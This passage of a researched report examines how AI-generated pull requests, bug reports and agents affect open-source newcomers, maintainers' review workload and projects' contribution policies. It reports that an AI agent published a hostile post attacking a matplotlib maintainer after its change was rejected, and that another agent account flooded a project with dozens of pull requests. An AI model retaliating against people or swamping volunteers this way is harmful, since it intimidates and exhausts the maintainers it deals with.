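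*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. When requests to a simulated assistant cost less, people made more of them, and those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked. The kind of help seems to matter more than the presence of AI. But in most of these experiments people chose what to ask for, which leaves the same doubt as in the Trio study. A much better test would be to assign some newcomers at random to an assistant that only explains.

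A project maintainer can't see whether AI helped a newcomer learn or replaced the learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output while one has learned a lot and the other very little. Among users with no link to the teams at two elite contests, those whose records looked more like AI replacing practice improved more slowly. The pattern didn't appear among users linked to those teams, probably because the contests forbid AI and so select people who have actually acquired the skill. Open-source projects have no such exam, though code review came closest to one as long as the person answering the reviewer's questions had to understand the code.

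### Whether AI-assisted first-timers come back

No study seems to have tracked whether first-time contributors who used AI return as often as those who didn't. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their finding covers all newcomers to a project that adopted agents. Both these newcomers and those in the comparison projects include people who used AI and people who didn't.

Such a study would have to identify AI use, which people often don't disclose. It would also have to separate beginners from experienced developers who only want to fix one thing, since agents make such visits easier. The retention rate rose in the earlier example as the project lost people, but here it could fall without any such loss. Suppose 12 of 100 first-time contributors used to return, and agents bring 50 more people who each send one fix and leave. The rate falls from 12 to 8 percent, although 12 people still return.

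People may also return for reasons that have little to do with code. In a post for stdlib, Averick argues that AI gives newcomers choice and progress but no connection to anyone in the project. Averick recommends inviting people in and giving them a small responsibility, such as joining a call or writing documentation nobody else wants to write. Asking for some effort on the project's terms would also show who is serious, which a plausible pull request no longer does. Nobody has tested whether such invitations keep AI-assisted newcomers around. A project could test this fairly easily by inviting a random half of its first-time contributors and comparing how many from each half are still there six months later.

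## AI-written contributions and the work of reviewing them

Newcomers, regulars and people running agents all send their changes to the same few maintainers. Writing the change used to be the slow part. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that anyone can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much work as before. The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began joining the Usenet discussion network faster than its regulars could teach them the customs. GitHub adds that most contributors act in good faith, but enough submissions can still overwhelm a project.

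Maintainers call the worst submissions AI slop. The analyst firm RedMonk distinguishes slop from the ordinary bad code that projects have always received. People produce slop when they paste an issue into ChatGPT and submit the output without checking that it works. The term also covers convincing reports of security flaws that don't exist.

### A review queue in numbers

A reviewer has to work out whether a change is correct, fits the project's design, is covered by the tests, and will still be maintainable in five years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maintainer of the river-gauge library has five hours a week for reviewing. A change worth accepting takes 30 minutes to review, and one that isn't takes 15.

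| One week | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes worth accepting | 8 | 8 |
| Other changes | 2 | 12 |
| Time on changes worth accepting | 4 h | 4 h |
| Time on the others | 0.5 h | 3 h |
| Total review time needed | 4.5 h | 7 h |

The library gets no more good changes than before, but the maintainer falls two hours further behind every week. After ten weeks the queue holds 20 hours of work, or four weeks of reviewing, so somebody like Ines who sends a good first fix at that point waits a month for a reply.

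The result depends heavily on the assumption that the maintainer needs 15 minutes to spot a bad change. If it took two minutes, the 12 bad changes would take 24 minutes, and the week's work would be slightly shorter than before AI. So code that doesn't run adds little work. Bad changes take longer to review when the code runs, the description is tidy, and only a close reading shows that they fix the wrong thing.

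### Effort as a sign of good faith

Writing a plausible change used to take hours of reading the project's code, which kept the number of submissions down. Someone who put in that time also probably had the problem they described and would stay to answer questions about it.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of how open source has changed from 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service attack, floods a server with so many requests that it can't answer the real ones.) One project received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. Another received a nonsensical AI-generated issue, then a pull request that supposedly fixed it by deleting large blocks of code. One blogger complained that rejecting such changes takes longer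 than writing the code.

Some mentors also miss seeing contributors' mistakes. One wrote that a patch used to show what had confused the contributor and which design decisions they had struggled with, but that LLMs now hide this. Fluent code could come from someone who understands all of it or none of it, so the reviewer no longer knows what to explain.

People have always had other motives for contributing, such as a better résumé. Several Reddit commenters suspect job seekers of filling their GitHub profiles with AI-written changes, and one worried about accounts that build up a believable history to attack projects later. People padded profiles and built up such accounts before AI assistants, but it took more work.

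### Merge rates in 294 popular projects

These accounts come from people annoyed enough to write them, so Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data from 294 GitHub projects with at least 5,000 stars, drawn from a directory of repositories that offer beginner issues. The data cover 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues from 2023 to 2025, excluding accounts marked as bots. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each measure's normal level and weekly variation in 2023 and 2024, then used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the gap between the forecast and the actual figures.

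| 2025 compared with the forecast | Everyone | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +6.8% | +6.9% | +5.8% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |
| Issues | −8.1% | −12.4% | +4.0% (could be chance) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

These percentages are relative. For one-time contributors, the merged share was 9 points below the forecast, which implies about 41 percent instead of roughly half. This is the study's strongest result, and it fits the falling acceptance rate that Hoshikawa and colleagues found for beginner issues.

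The evidence of a flood is weaker. The estimated excess is about 520 pull requests a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of them, and the rest came from repeat contributors, who include the projects' own developers. Kibana, Elastic's dashboard software, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the estimated excess. Elastic's employees probably write most of Kibana's changes. Some projects may well have had a flood that the average hides.

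The study also has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth, looks like an effect of AI. To check the model, the team ran it as if the change had come in January 2024. This test showed no false effect on pull requests but did show one on issues, so issues were already changing before 2025. People who take their problems to an assistant would presumably file fewer issues, though the study doesn't test that.

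Afroz and colleagues then interviewed 11 maintainers, mostly from projects with more than 100 contributors, about how they cope. Much of their approach is to read less. One maintainer rejects huge rewrites that nobody approved, and another closes whatever looks AI-generated. The team drew 11 strategies from the interviews and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. Stricter automated tests (73 percent) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71 percent) were the most popular. Using AI reviewers as a first filter got 48 percent. Spreading the sorting work over more people is the only one of these four that adds human hours, but most projects probably have nobody to ask, and it came last at 34 percent.

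### Pull requests that maintainers labeled slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted only pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, rather than trying to detect AI. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label, and removed 173 false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors in just 76 projects.

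The first contribution that maintainers marked dates from July 2024. They marked only a handful a month until the summer of 2025, then 13 from September, 50 from October, and 342 from May 2026. The counts for June and July 2026 were about the same as for May. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, received 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, received 291, together 42 percent of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five.

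The median pull request labeled as slop has one commit and touches two files, the same as in a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 labeled pull requests, compared with 85 percent in the earlier study. The labeling explains part of that gap, because people don't label a change as slop if they want to accept it. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours, and the median received one comment. Only 14 percent of contributors disclosed up front that they had used AI.

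The researchers read the discussions to find out why maintainers had objected. Common reasons were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122), and simply looking AI-generated (117). For 439 submissions, the largest group, the maintainers gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, although some projects may have a policy of not replying to such submissions. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439.

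The study does not count slop that a maintainer closed without using one of those words. Part of the increase may also come from the word "slop" becoming a meme during the period. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the problem may be milder across open source as a whole than it feels in the worst-hit projects, where they think people are right to feel overwhelmed.

### Burnout and project size

Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October 2026, reports that maintainers consider 25 percent of incoming pull requests slop, and 31 percent on projects with more than 50 contributors. Since the rise of generative AI, 59 percent of all maintainers have seen contributions grow, as have 69 percent of those on the larger projects.

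Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64 percent of large-project maintainers say AI-assisted contributions have lengthened reviews. Carter, who heads the foundation's research, describes submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests and show no understanding of the project's design. Large projects attract more strangers, and a change to a large codebase can go wrong in more ways, which may offset the advantage of having more reviewers.

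Carter also writes that burnout has displaced code quality as the main concern on large projects. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) gives the figures as 63 percent for burnout and 60 percent for quality. The survey had 234 respondents, and only 111 answered the question about slop. If the large-project maintainers are a subset of those 111, the gap is about three people at most. A single survey also can't show that one worry has displaced another, only that the two are now about equal. It is still notable that nearly two thirds of these maintainers are concerned about burnout.

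Rudra notes that the foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social channels and those of partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the study. Maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the 25 percent is a guess by a small and probably unrepresentative group. Raskin and colleagues' count of 76 projects out of 10,000 is an undercount. The true figure for an ordinary project lies somewhere between the two, which is a wide range.

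Contributors to the same survey described the situation more favorably. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that six in ten say they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully, and hardly any admit to sending it unchecked. About one in five say they never mention that they used AI. People who answer a foundation's survey are probably more careful than people who send slop, and they may also overstate how careful they are.

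### curl, Godot and matplotlib

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a vast number of devices, used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws. This is called a bug bounty. AI made it cheap to try for the money, and the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, as Afroz and colleagues recount. To find one real flaw, the volunteers had to read 20 or 30 reports instead of six. In January 2026 the project ended the bounty after six years.

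Zorz writes that by April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was saying the project had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports," nearly all of them made with AI. Removing the payment probably drove off people who only wanted money, and the models had become better at finding real flaws. Both changes happened within a few months, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

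In February 2026, Rémi Verschelde, a maintainer of the Godot game engine, posted that AI slop was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing" for the people who review the project's pull requests. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the reviewers as severely exhausted. Neither source gives the number of submissions to Godot or the hours reviewers spent on them.

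In early 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After the project rejected it, the agent published a hostile post about the maintainer responsible. Rejected contributors have done this too, but a person has to be angry enough to write the post, whereas an agent can produce an attack as easily as it produced the pull request. If such attacks became common, maintainers would have to consider the consequences of rejecting a change as well as the time it takes to review. One incident doesn't show that they are common, though the OECD's entry also lists harassment among the harms from agents that deal with maintainers on their own.

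### Losing the person on the other side

*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a session at the 2026 EuroPython conference in which 15 maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI for more than two hours. pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific Python software, organized the session as a pilot for its research. The organizers expected to hear about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. One said, "We need to see the human on the other side."

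Maintainers often can't tell whether AI wrote a contribution. One maintainer told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it themselves the night before. This suspicion falls on honest newcomers as well as on people who submit low-quality AI output, and a beginner who spent an evening on a first change may not come back after being accused.

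Contributors who use an agent may also feel self-sufficient and not realize they should talk to the maintainer. They keep sending changes, sometimes large ones, while the maintainer tries to get their attention. Wasser wonders whether this is partly because contributors no longer see maintainers answering questions in public. This is the project's side of Mara Averick's argument about invisible users.

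The group also discussed "karma farming," or opening many pull requests on well-known projects to improve a GitHub profile. One maintainer redid small bot-generated fixes by hand to avoid giving an agent credit. Wasser banned an account that was clearly an agent after it sent dozens of pull requests within hours to a tool she maintains, for issues nobody had yet assessed.

The session was one conversation among people who had chosen to attend, so it isn't evidence of how common these feelings are. Their views of AI also varied a lot, from refusing to use it to relying on it fully, and some had left the technology industry because of the strain. The session is useful because the organizers had come to discuss something else.

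For many of these maintainers, the reason to keep going was helping someone fix a bug and watching them improve. Reviewing Ines's six lines was worth the time partly because she might learn something and return. If she pastes each review comment into an assistant and sends back its output, the code still improves, but she hasn't learned why files with no date matter, so the next change may need the same comment. The maintainer has done the teaching and gets only six lines that an agent could have written without it. A mentor on the list that Afroz and colleagues studied said it felt like doing "free work for robots," and another asked, "am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?"

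A maintainer could put the lesson in the instruction file that agents read, and future submissions might then get it right, but that wouldn't train a person who might one day take over the library. An attendee at a similar session at PyCon US, quoted by pyOpenSci, said AI had made "growing long-term contributors very hard." Someone wrote on the mentors' list that several groups within the Python project were taking the year off because of burnout.

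### Maintainers who are happier with AI

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal windows. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80 percent of its pull requests now involve AI. He writes that early on, users' private copies of the code were full of AI-written patches that hid symptoms without fixing the cause. Over the past year, the fixes have mostly been roughly right, though many still need work.

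Maintainers used to answer complaints with "patches welcome," knowing that few users could write one. Now de Icaza gets detailed pull requests instead of bug reports. De Icaza takes each one as a sign that somebody hit a real problem and cared enough to send a fix, and considers that better guidance than a maintainer's own wish list. This inference is more reliable for a specialized library than for a famous project, where the sender may only want a line on a résumé.

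SwiftTerm also has what de Icaza calls "promptsplainers," people who trust a chatbot over the maintainer and paste review comments into the chatbot. De Icaza finds even an occasional one infuriating, but sees them as people who could learn to use the tools well. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza has two AI tools review it, and they regularly find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. If a contributor disappears, de Icaza finishes the work.

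De Icaza also offered Godot a small fix that de Icaza's team had already used in production, but Godot rejected it because de Icaza had disclosed the use of AI. The team has 60 to 80 such improvements and can keep them in its own copy of Godot.

Ben Balter's case is different because the AI work comes from Balter's own agents. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a WordPress document-management plugin that Balter began in 2011 and had nearly abandoned. Balter made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024, and the plugin once went 14 months without a release, although the UK's Ministry of Justice depends on it. By early November 2026, the plugin had 756 commits for the year, more than in any previous year, and Balter's agents had made 478 of them. Balter reads every change and says that, until agents took over the chores, catching up had been a greater burden than ignoring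 the project.

Balter knows what each agent was supposed to do, decides how many changes to ask for, and can stop at any time. A maintainer facing strangers' submissions has none of those advantages. Balter's experience shows that agents can clear a backlog, which helps the many projects with one tired owner, but it doesn't show that reviewing other people's AI-written code is pleasant.

The plugin also survived until 2026 because it recruited a maintainer in the older way, through a bug report. In 2017 a stranger named Neil James reported a bug and stayed. James did most of the work in nearly every year from 2019 to 2024 and made another 138 commits in 2026. If an agent had worked around the bug in 2017 without reporting it, James would have saved some time, but the plugin might never have gained its second maintainer.

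### Would better models reduce the work?

The invented review queue suggests that better models alone could increase the maintainer's workload. If all 20 weekly changes to the river-gauge library were worth accepting, each would need a full 30-minute review, and the total would rise from 7 hours to 10. The library would benefit from getting 20 good changes instead of eight, but the maintainer would still have only five hours for review.

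AI can also speed up reviewing. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet submissions, and that people who use AI estimate it cuts review time by more than 40 percent. With a 40 percent cut, the 20 changes would take 6 hours to review, which is still too many, but with a 50 percent cut they would just fit. Whether maintainers can keep up therefore depends on whether review speeds up faster than submissions grow, and nobody seems to have measured maintainers' hours over time. Developers' estimates of their own time savings aren't a good substitute, and Zhang and colleagues found slightly deeper reviews after projects adopted agents, which would take more time.

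The reasons that Raskin and colleagues collected suggest which problems better models could fix. Maintainers cited failed builds, incorrect fixes and missing proof of testing 173 times. A stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes. Maintainers objected 264 times to changes that duplicated existing work, solved a problem nobody had, or otherwise ignored what the project needed. An agent could avoid some of these by checking for duplicates before submitting. But maintainers would still have to decide whether the library should support another type of gauge, however well the code is written.

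Correct submissions can also be a burden. Afroz and colleagues describe Linux kernel developers who received so many duplicate AI-generated reports of security flaws that they moved these reports off their private security list. If many people use similar tools on the same code, they will find the same flaws, and a reviewer gains nothing from reading the tenth accurate report of one.

So far, the evidence that the burden of reviewing is easing comes from curl, which had just stopped paying for reports, and from SwiftTerm, which has one very experienced maintainer and a manageable queue. De Icaza says that scaling this kind of review is a separate problem for projects whose few core maintainers already have too much to do. The number of contributions labeled as slop leveled off in mid-2026 but didn't decline, and in October most large-project maintainers still said that reviews were taking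 longer. De Icaza pays for the AI reviews personally because many casual contributors can't afford the best models. De Icaza is glad to do so for one library, but somebody else would have to pay for a project as large as Godot.

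## How projects change the rules for taking part

Maintainers who can't keep up with reviewing can change who may submit work and on what terms. Many have written these terms into an AI policy, either in a separate file or in a section of the contributor guide. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found 92 separate policy files among GitHub's 10,000 most popular active projects. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them.

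### From disclosure to closed pull requests

Disclosure rules require contributors to state whether they used AI, so that reviewers know how closely to look. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, want the statement in the pull request's description. They don't penalize AI use, but they reject changes if they suspect the contributor hid it. The maintainers of RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, also want each commit to name the tool. Contributors to the Python library requests, by contrast, must delete any line that lists an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel's maintainers stopped asking for model names because they didn't want to give software companies free advertising.

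Reviewers can rarely check a disclosure. Honesty can also backfire, as Miguel de Icaza found with Godot.

Accountability rules specify who must answer for a change. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on server clusters, makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution" and never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer. The social network Mastodon has the same "sole party" sentence in its policy, so projects are probably copying one another's policies. Under such a rule, Ines could use an assistant to write her six lines, but she would have to explain them herself during review.

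Some projects also ban AI-written comments. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide comments they believe a machine wrote. This could hurt people who are uncomfortable writing in English. That discomfort had already put some students off the LAMMPS forum. Directus, a content management system, lets contributors use AI to draft or translate what they write.

Other rules apply only to new contributors. Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, closes their pull requests if an LLM wrote most of the code with little human input. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once. Two of the policy revisions that Hora and colleagues list instead ban the use of AI on beginners' tasks, which are issues that are labeled easy and come with instructions.

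Some projects require an issue before a pull request, so that maintainers can reject an idea before anyone writes the code. PyTorch, a machine learning library, accepts only pull requests linked to an issue that is ready for someone to work on. GitHub describes Ghostty, a terminal program, as moving to an invitation-only model that requires discussion before code. Under Ghostty's policy that "Bad AI drivers will be denounced," the project puts people who send slop on a public list that blocks them from contributing again. Other projects may use the list too.

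Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which a trusted maintainer must vouch for people before they can take part. Ines could probably have found someone to vouch for her, because she had discussed her bug with a maintainer before sending a fix. Someone who had worked everything out with an assistant would first have to approach a maintainer. The rule may be meant to require that contact, but it also makes entry harder for shy people.

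Projects that ban AI contributions outright often do so because of copyright concerns. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines anything its maintainers believe contains AI output, because the legal status of that output is unsettled. Zig, a programming language, bans AI-generated text as well as code. The project moved from GitHub to another host, Codeberg, and expected fewer violations there because GitHub had been promoting its AI tools heavily. No project can enforce a ban against someone who uses a good model and lies about it.

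A few projects have stopped taking outside pull requests. tldraw, a library for building drawing tools, closes them automatically and calls this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions." PocketBase, a small database server, also limited pull requests to existing collaborators because of LLM spam, but it invites others to propose fixes by opening an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code.

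### What two surveys of AI policies found

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, analyzed the rules of 67 projects and communities as of February 2026. They found 37 by searching GitHub's 800 most-starred projects and 30 by following links from discussions in which projects had set their rules. This is a good way to find a variety of policies but, as the researchers point out, it can't show how common each kind is.

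Two researchers sorted the projects by the reasoning behind their rules. Fourteen were prohibitionist, meaning their maintainers think review can't remove the main risk, such as unclear copyright. Forty allowed AI under special conditions, such as disclosure or a named person who answers for the code. The remaining 13 applied the same quality standards to everyone. curl, for instance, holds contributors to its licensing and quality rules whether or not they used AI. Most of the researchers' disagreements were about the line between the last two groups, which was the hardest to draw.

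The reason maintainers gave most consistently was the work of reviewing submissions. The developers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, had received neat-looking code that "did nothing it said it did." Maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks TypeScript code, complained of "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance." Maintainers also cited long but uninformative bug reports, fake security reports, rewards that encourage bad submissions, copyright, and GitHub features that make AI submissions too easy. Submissions from insiders can also cause disputes. After a member of Node.js's steering committee submitted a 19,000-line change made with Claude Code, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted code.

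Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, or 12 percent. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organizations, for a total of 281.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change | 67.3% |
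| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI in issues, bug reports or security reports | 14.6% |

The typical policy allows AI, with conditions. An earlier version of the study found that 78 percent of 118 policies were permissive. The team takes the rise to 83 percent as a sign that projects aren't becoming stricter. That comparison is weak, because the later search also covered instruction files for coding agents, which AI-friendly projects are more likely to have.

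Estimates of the share of projects that ban AI range from 11 to 21 percent. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a tracker called Open Source Says No, which listed 221 projects on November 20, of which 24 (11 percent) banned AI-generated contributions. The share was 15 percent in Hora and colleagues' sample, and Yang and colleagues classified 21 percent of theirs as prohibitionist. These differences more likely reflect how each group chose its projects than a decline over 2026.

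Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against slop in the policies. Of these, 91 were for closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 for banning users, and 26 for refusing autonomous agents. Only nine restricted new or outside contributors, six required prior approval, and three stopped accepting pull requests. Formal barriers to newcomers are therefore rare in written policies, but projects may well have more of them in practice, since a maintainer can change a setting on GitHub without writing a policy.

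### GitHub's settings and who they affect

GitHub added most of these settings during 2026. A collaborator here is someone with write access, meaning permission to change the project's code directly.

| 2026 | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| February | Turn pull requests off, or let only collaborators open them |
| June 17 | Cap the number of pull requests each outsider may have open |
| June 29 | Let only collaborators open issues |
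| August | Set the cap for all of an organization's projects at once |
| October 28 | Exempt people automatically if their account is old enough or they have enough accepted changes |

GitHub (2026) presented the February settings as a way to manage quality, for example during critical phases of development. The June cap limits how many pull requests each person can have open in a project. According to GitHub, people at the limit must close a pull request or get it merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests from a person's AI agents do count, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The August change, described in GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), lets maintainers set limits for a whole organization instead of repeating the setting for every project.

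Developers of GRASS, a program for analyzing maps and geographic data, discussed on their mailing list in August GitHub's cap on how many pull requests a user can have open. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, noted that the cap can be any number from 1 to 1,000. Choinière preferred to exempt nobody until people complained, in case someone hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

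The cap is the setting least likely to hurt newcomers, who usually have only one change to send. It probably won't stop most slop, because the people who send slop also tend to send few pull requests each. The 1,786 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied came from 1,074 people, an average of about 1.7 each. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per person in every project would have stopped at most 712 of them, or 40 percent. The actual cap would stop fewer, because people can open another pull request once one is closed, and maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The cap should work much better against accounts like the agent that sent dozens of pull requests to Wasser's project within hours.

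Limiting pull requests to collaborators blocks them from everyone else, including newcomers offering a first fix. GitHub's issue setting goes further by blocking everyone without write access from creating issues anywhere in the project, including from comments and discussions. With both settings on, Ines could neither fix the misleading error message nor report it. Chiang worries most about the issue setting, because issues are how people who don't write code report problems.

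GitHub acknowledged in February that restrictions "can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith." It responds that the controls are optional and maintainers can adjust them. October's exemptions also favor people with older accounts or previously accepted changes, and a genuine beginner may have neither.

### LLVM's argument about who has to understand the code

LLVM translates programs into instructions that processors can run, and companies including Apple, Google and NVIDIA support it. Its contributors began debating an AI policy on the project's public forum in May 2024. For a master's thesis, *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities*, Savva (2026) analyzed 195 replies in four threads up to February 2026, using Lave and Wenger's theory to interpret the debate as a dispute about apprenticeship.

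In the first thread, a leader proposed a permissive policy because contributors were already responsible for the code they submitted. Some reviewers wanted mandatory disclosure, and one called maintainers' attention "our most precious, scarce resource."

The second thread, in September 2025, turned to newcomers after participants cited a recent graduate's AI-assisted pull request as an example of what was overwhelming reviewers. The graduate added a disclosure to the pull request and replied that they had spent days planning and reviewing the code. They blamed its poor quality on having almost no experience with compilers. If so, the problem was inexperience, which code review has always helped beginners overcome. Another participant, who used AI because they couldn't program well enough to contribute without it, asked whether people like them were a burden to the project.

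In the third thread, participants discussed a draft policy that called some contributions "extractive," meaning that they took more of reviewers' time than they were worth. Several thought this unfair to beginners, who can't know in advance what reviewers will find worthwhile. One leader wanted stricter rules for new contributors than for established ones, and another wanted a complete ban.

The draft in the fourth thread, from December 2025, requires a "human in the loop." Contributors must understand a change well enough to answer questions about it during review and must label substantial AI-generated content. The draft includes a warning that passing a maintainer's feedback to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow, and does not sustain our community." The project's council accepted this version.

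One participant objected that "Ownership is not a ticket that one must purchase before entering the park." They meant that people come to understand a project by working on it with others, so a project shouldn't demand full understanding before they contribute. Lave and Wenger's theory seems to support this, since the apprentices they describe take part long before they master the craft. But those apprentices also begin with tasks they can manage. A beginner can meet LLVM's rule by sending a small change that they fully understand, as Ines did. The rule excludes people who can't program and want to send an AI-written change they don't understand.

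The apprenticeship interpretation is partly Savva's own. Protecting reviewers and holding contributors accountable were the most common concerns, with 26 mentions each across the four threads, while including newcomers was mentioned five times, all in the second thread. Some participants did make the apprenticeship argument, though. One leader said that newcomers take more effort than they contribute at first, but that some later become maintainers, which the project needs in the long term.

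The policy may not save reviewers much time either. One participant suspected that checking whether a change meets the standard takes nearly as much work as a full review. Participants also argued over whether a change that maintainers had merged without disclosing AI use broke the rules. The thesis covers events only up to the policy's adoption, so it can't show whether newcomers now learn more or whether fewer arrive.

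### ESLint stops paying outside contributors

ESLint is a widely used tool that finds likely mistakes in JavaScript code. From 2022, it paid outsiders for any substantial contribution, including documentation and answering questions on Discord. The money came from a "contributor pool" of $1,000 a month at first and later 10 percent of the project's monthly income. Payments totaled $51,180 from 2022 to 2025, nearly half of it ($24,680) for 2025. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), written by the project's creator, Nicholas Zakas, announced the end of the program on November 13.

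Zakas says the growing cost wasn't the reason. As AI-generated pull requests increased in 2025, the team decided not to pay for them, because their senders hadn't spent time learning how ESLint works. It asked contributors to disclose AI use, but only some did. The team then tried to identify AI-generated code on its own, which became harder as the models improved. People Zakas calls "AI monitors" also began accusing others of using AI, in public comments and in private messages to him. The team got tired of investigating, and by then AI-generated pull requests dominated the project.

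curl ended its bug bounty because the money attracted bad reports. At ESLint, the difficulty was that payment depended on who or what had written the code, which nobody could establish. Payments grew by 75 percent in 2025, even though the team had decided to exclude AI work. Human contributions may have grown that fast, or the team may have paid for some AI work without knowing it.

Zakas writes that most first-time contributors hadn't heard of the pool, but that it brought people back and introduced the project to many future team members, who are still there. He doesn't say how many, and some of them might have joined without the money. Even so, ESLint has ended a program that its creator credits with recruitment. Outsiders can still contribute, and the team still welcomes AI-generated changes. The decision also ended payments for answering questions on Discord, although Zakas's complaints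 are all about pull requests. Continuing those payments might have kept the part of the program that involved talking to people, though helpers can use AI for answers too.

### Attempts to restore contact

Entry rules mostly keep people out. Some communities are also looking for ways to bring newcomers and maintainers together, now that a pull request no longer shows that the contributor cares about the project.

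Grafana calls one approach "proof of effort." In their FOSDEM talk, Wagner and Allen favored having newcomers start by giving something to the community. It is hard to choose a task that shows a newcomer's own effort. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own computers. That helps reviewers, but an agent can run the tests and paste the results. Joining a call or helping another user over several weeks is harder to delegate, but it is also harder for people with little spare time.

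Mara Averick recommended that stdlib invite newcomers personally. This doesn't require detecting AI, because a newcomer's later involvement matters more than how they wrote their first change. But maintainers can only invite people they know about, so a project that has closed its issues and pull requests to outsiders has fewer people to invite.

Mentoring programs such as Google Summer of Code put newcomers in direct contact with mentors, though some mentors already feel that they are teaching a chatbot. GitHub also points to mentoring in the Python community and to Kubernetes, a system for managing software on server clusters, where newcomers learn what a useful contribution looks like.

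Meeting in person removes doubt about whether the other party is human, a concern the maintainers at EuroPython kept raising. But conferences cost money and mostly reach people who can travel. A volunteer like Ines might manage a monthly video call more easily.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these measures helps projects keep more newcomers now that developers use AI assistants. Some Summer of Code participants return as mentors, but that is weak evidence because the program selects people who are already keen. There is a little more evidence on the written policies. Hora and colleagues cite a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), which found that adopting a policy was associated with more disclosure, more maintainer engagement and richer review discussions. Neither Hora's team nor Yang's measured how the rules affect legitimate newcomers,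 and both call for more research on the rules' effects.

### Time saved now and maintainers lost later

In the river-gauge library's invented review queue, the eight good changes each week take 30 minutes each to review, and the 12 poor ones take 15 minutes each. Suppose three of the good changes and all 12 poor ones come from first-time contributors. Suppose also that if the library requires contributors to open an issue before submitting a change, one of the three first-timers with a good change gives up, and the maintainer can turn down all 12 poor ideas at the issue stage in five minutes each.

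| One week | Open to everyone | Issue required first | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes from regulars | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good changes from first-timers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other changes to review | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintainer's time | 7 h | 4 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |

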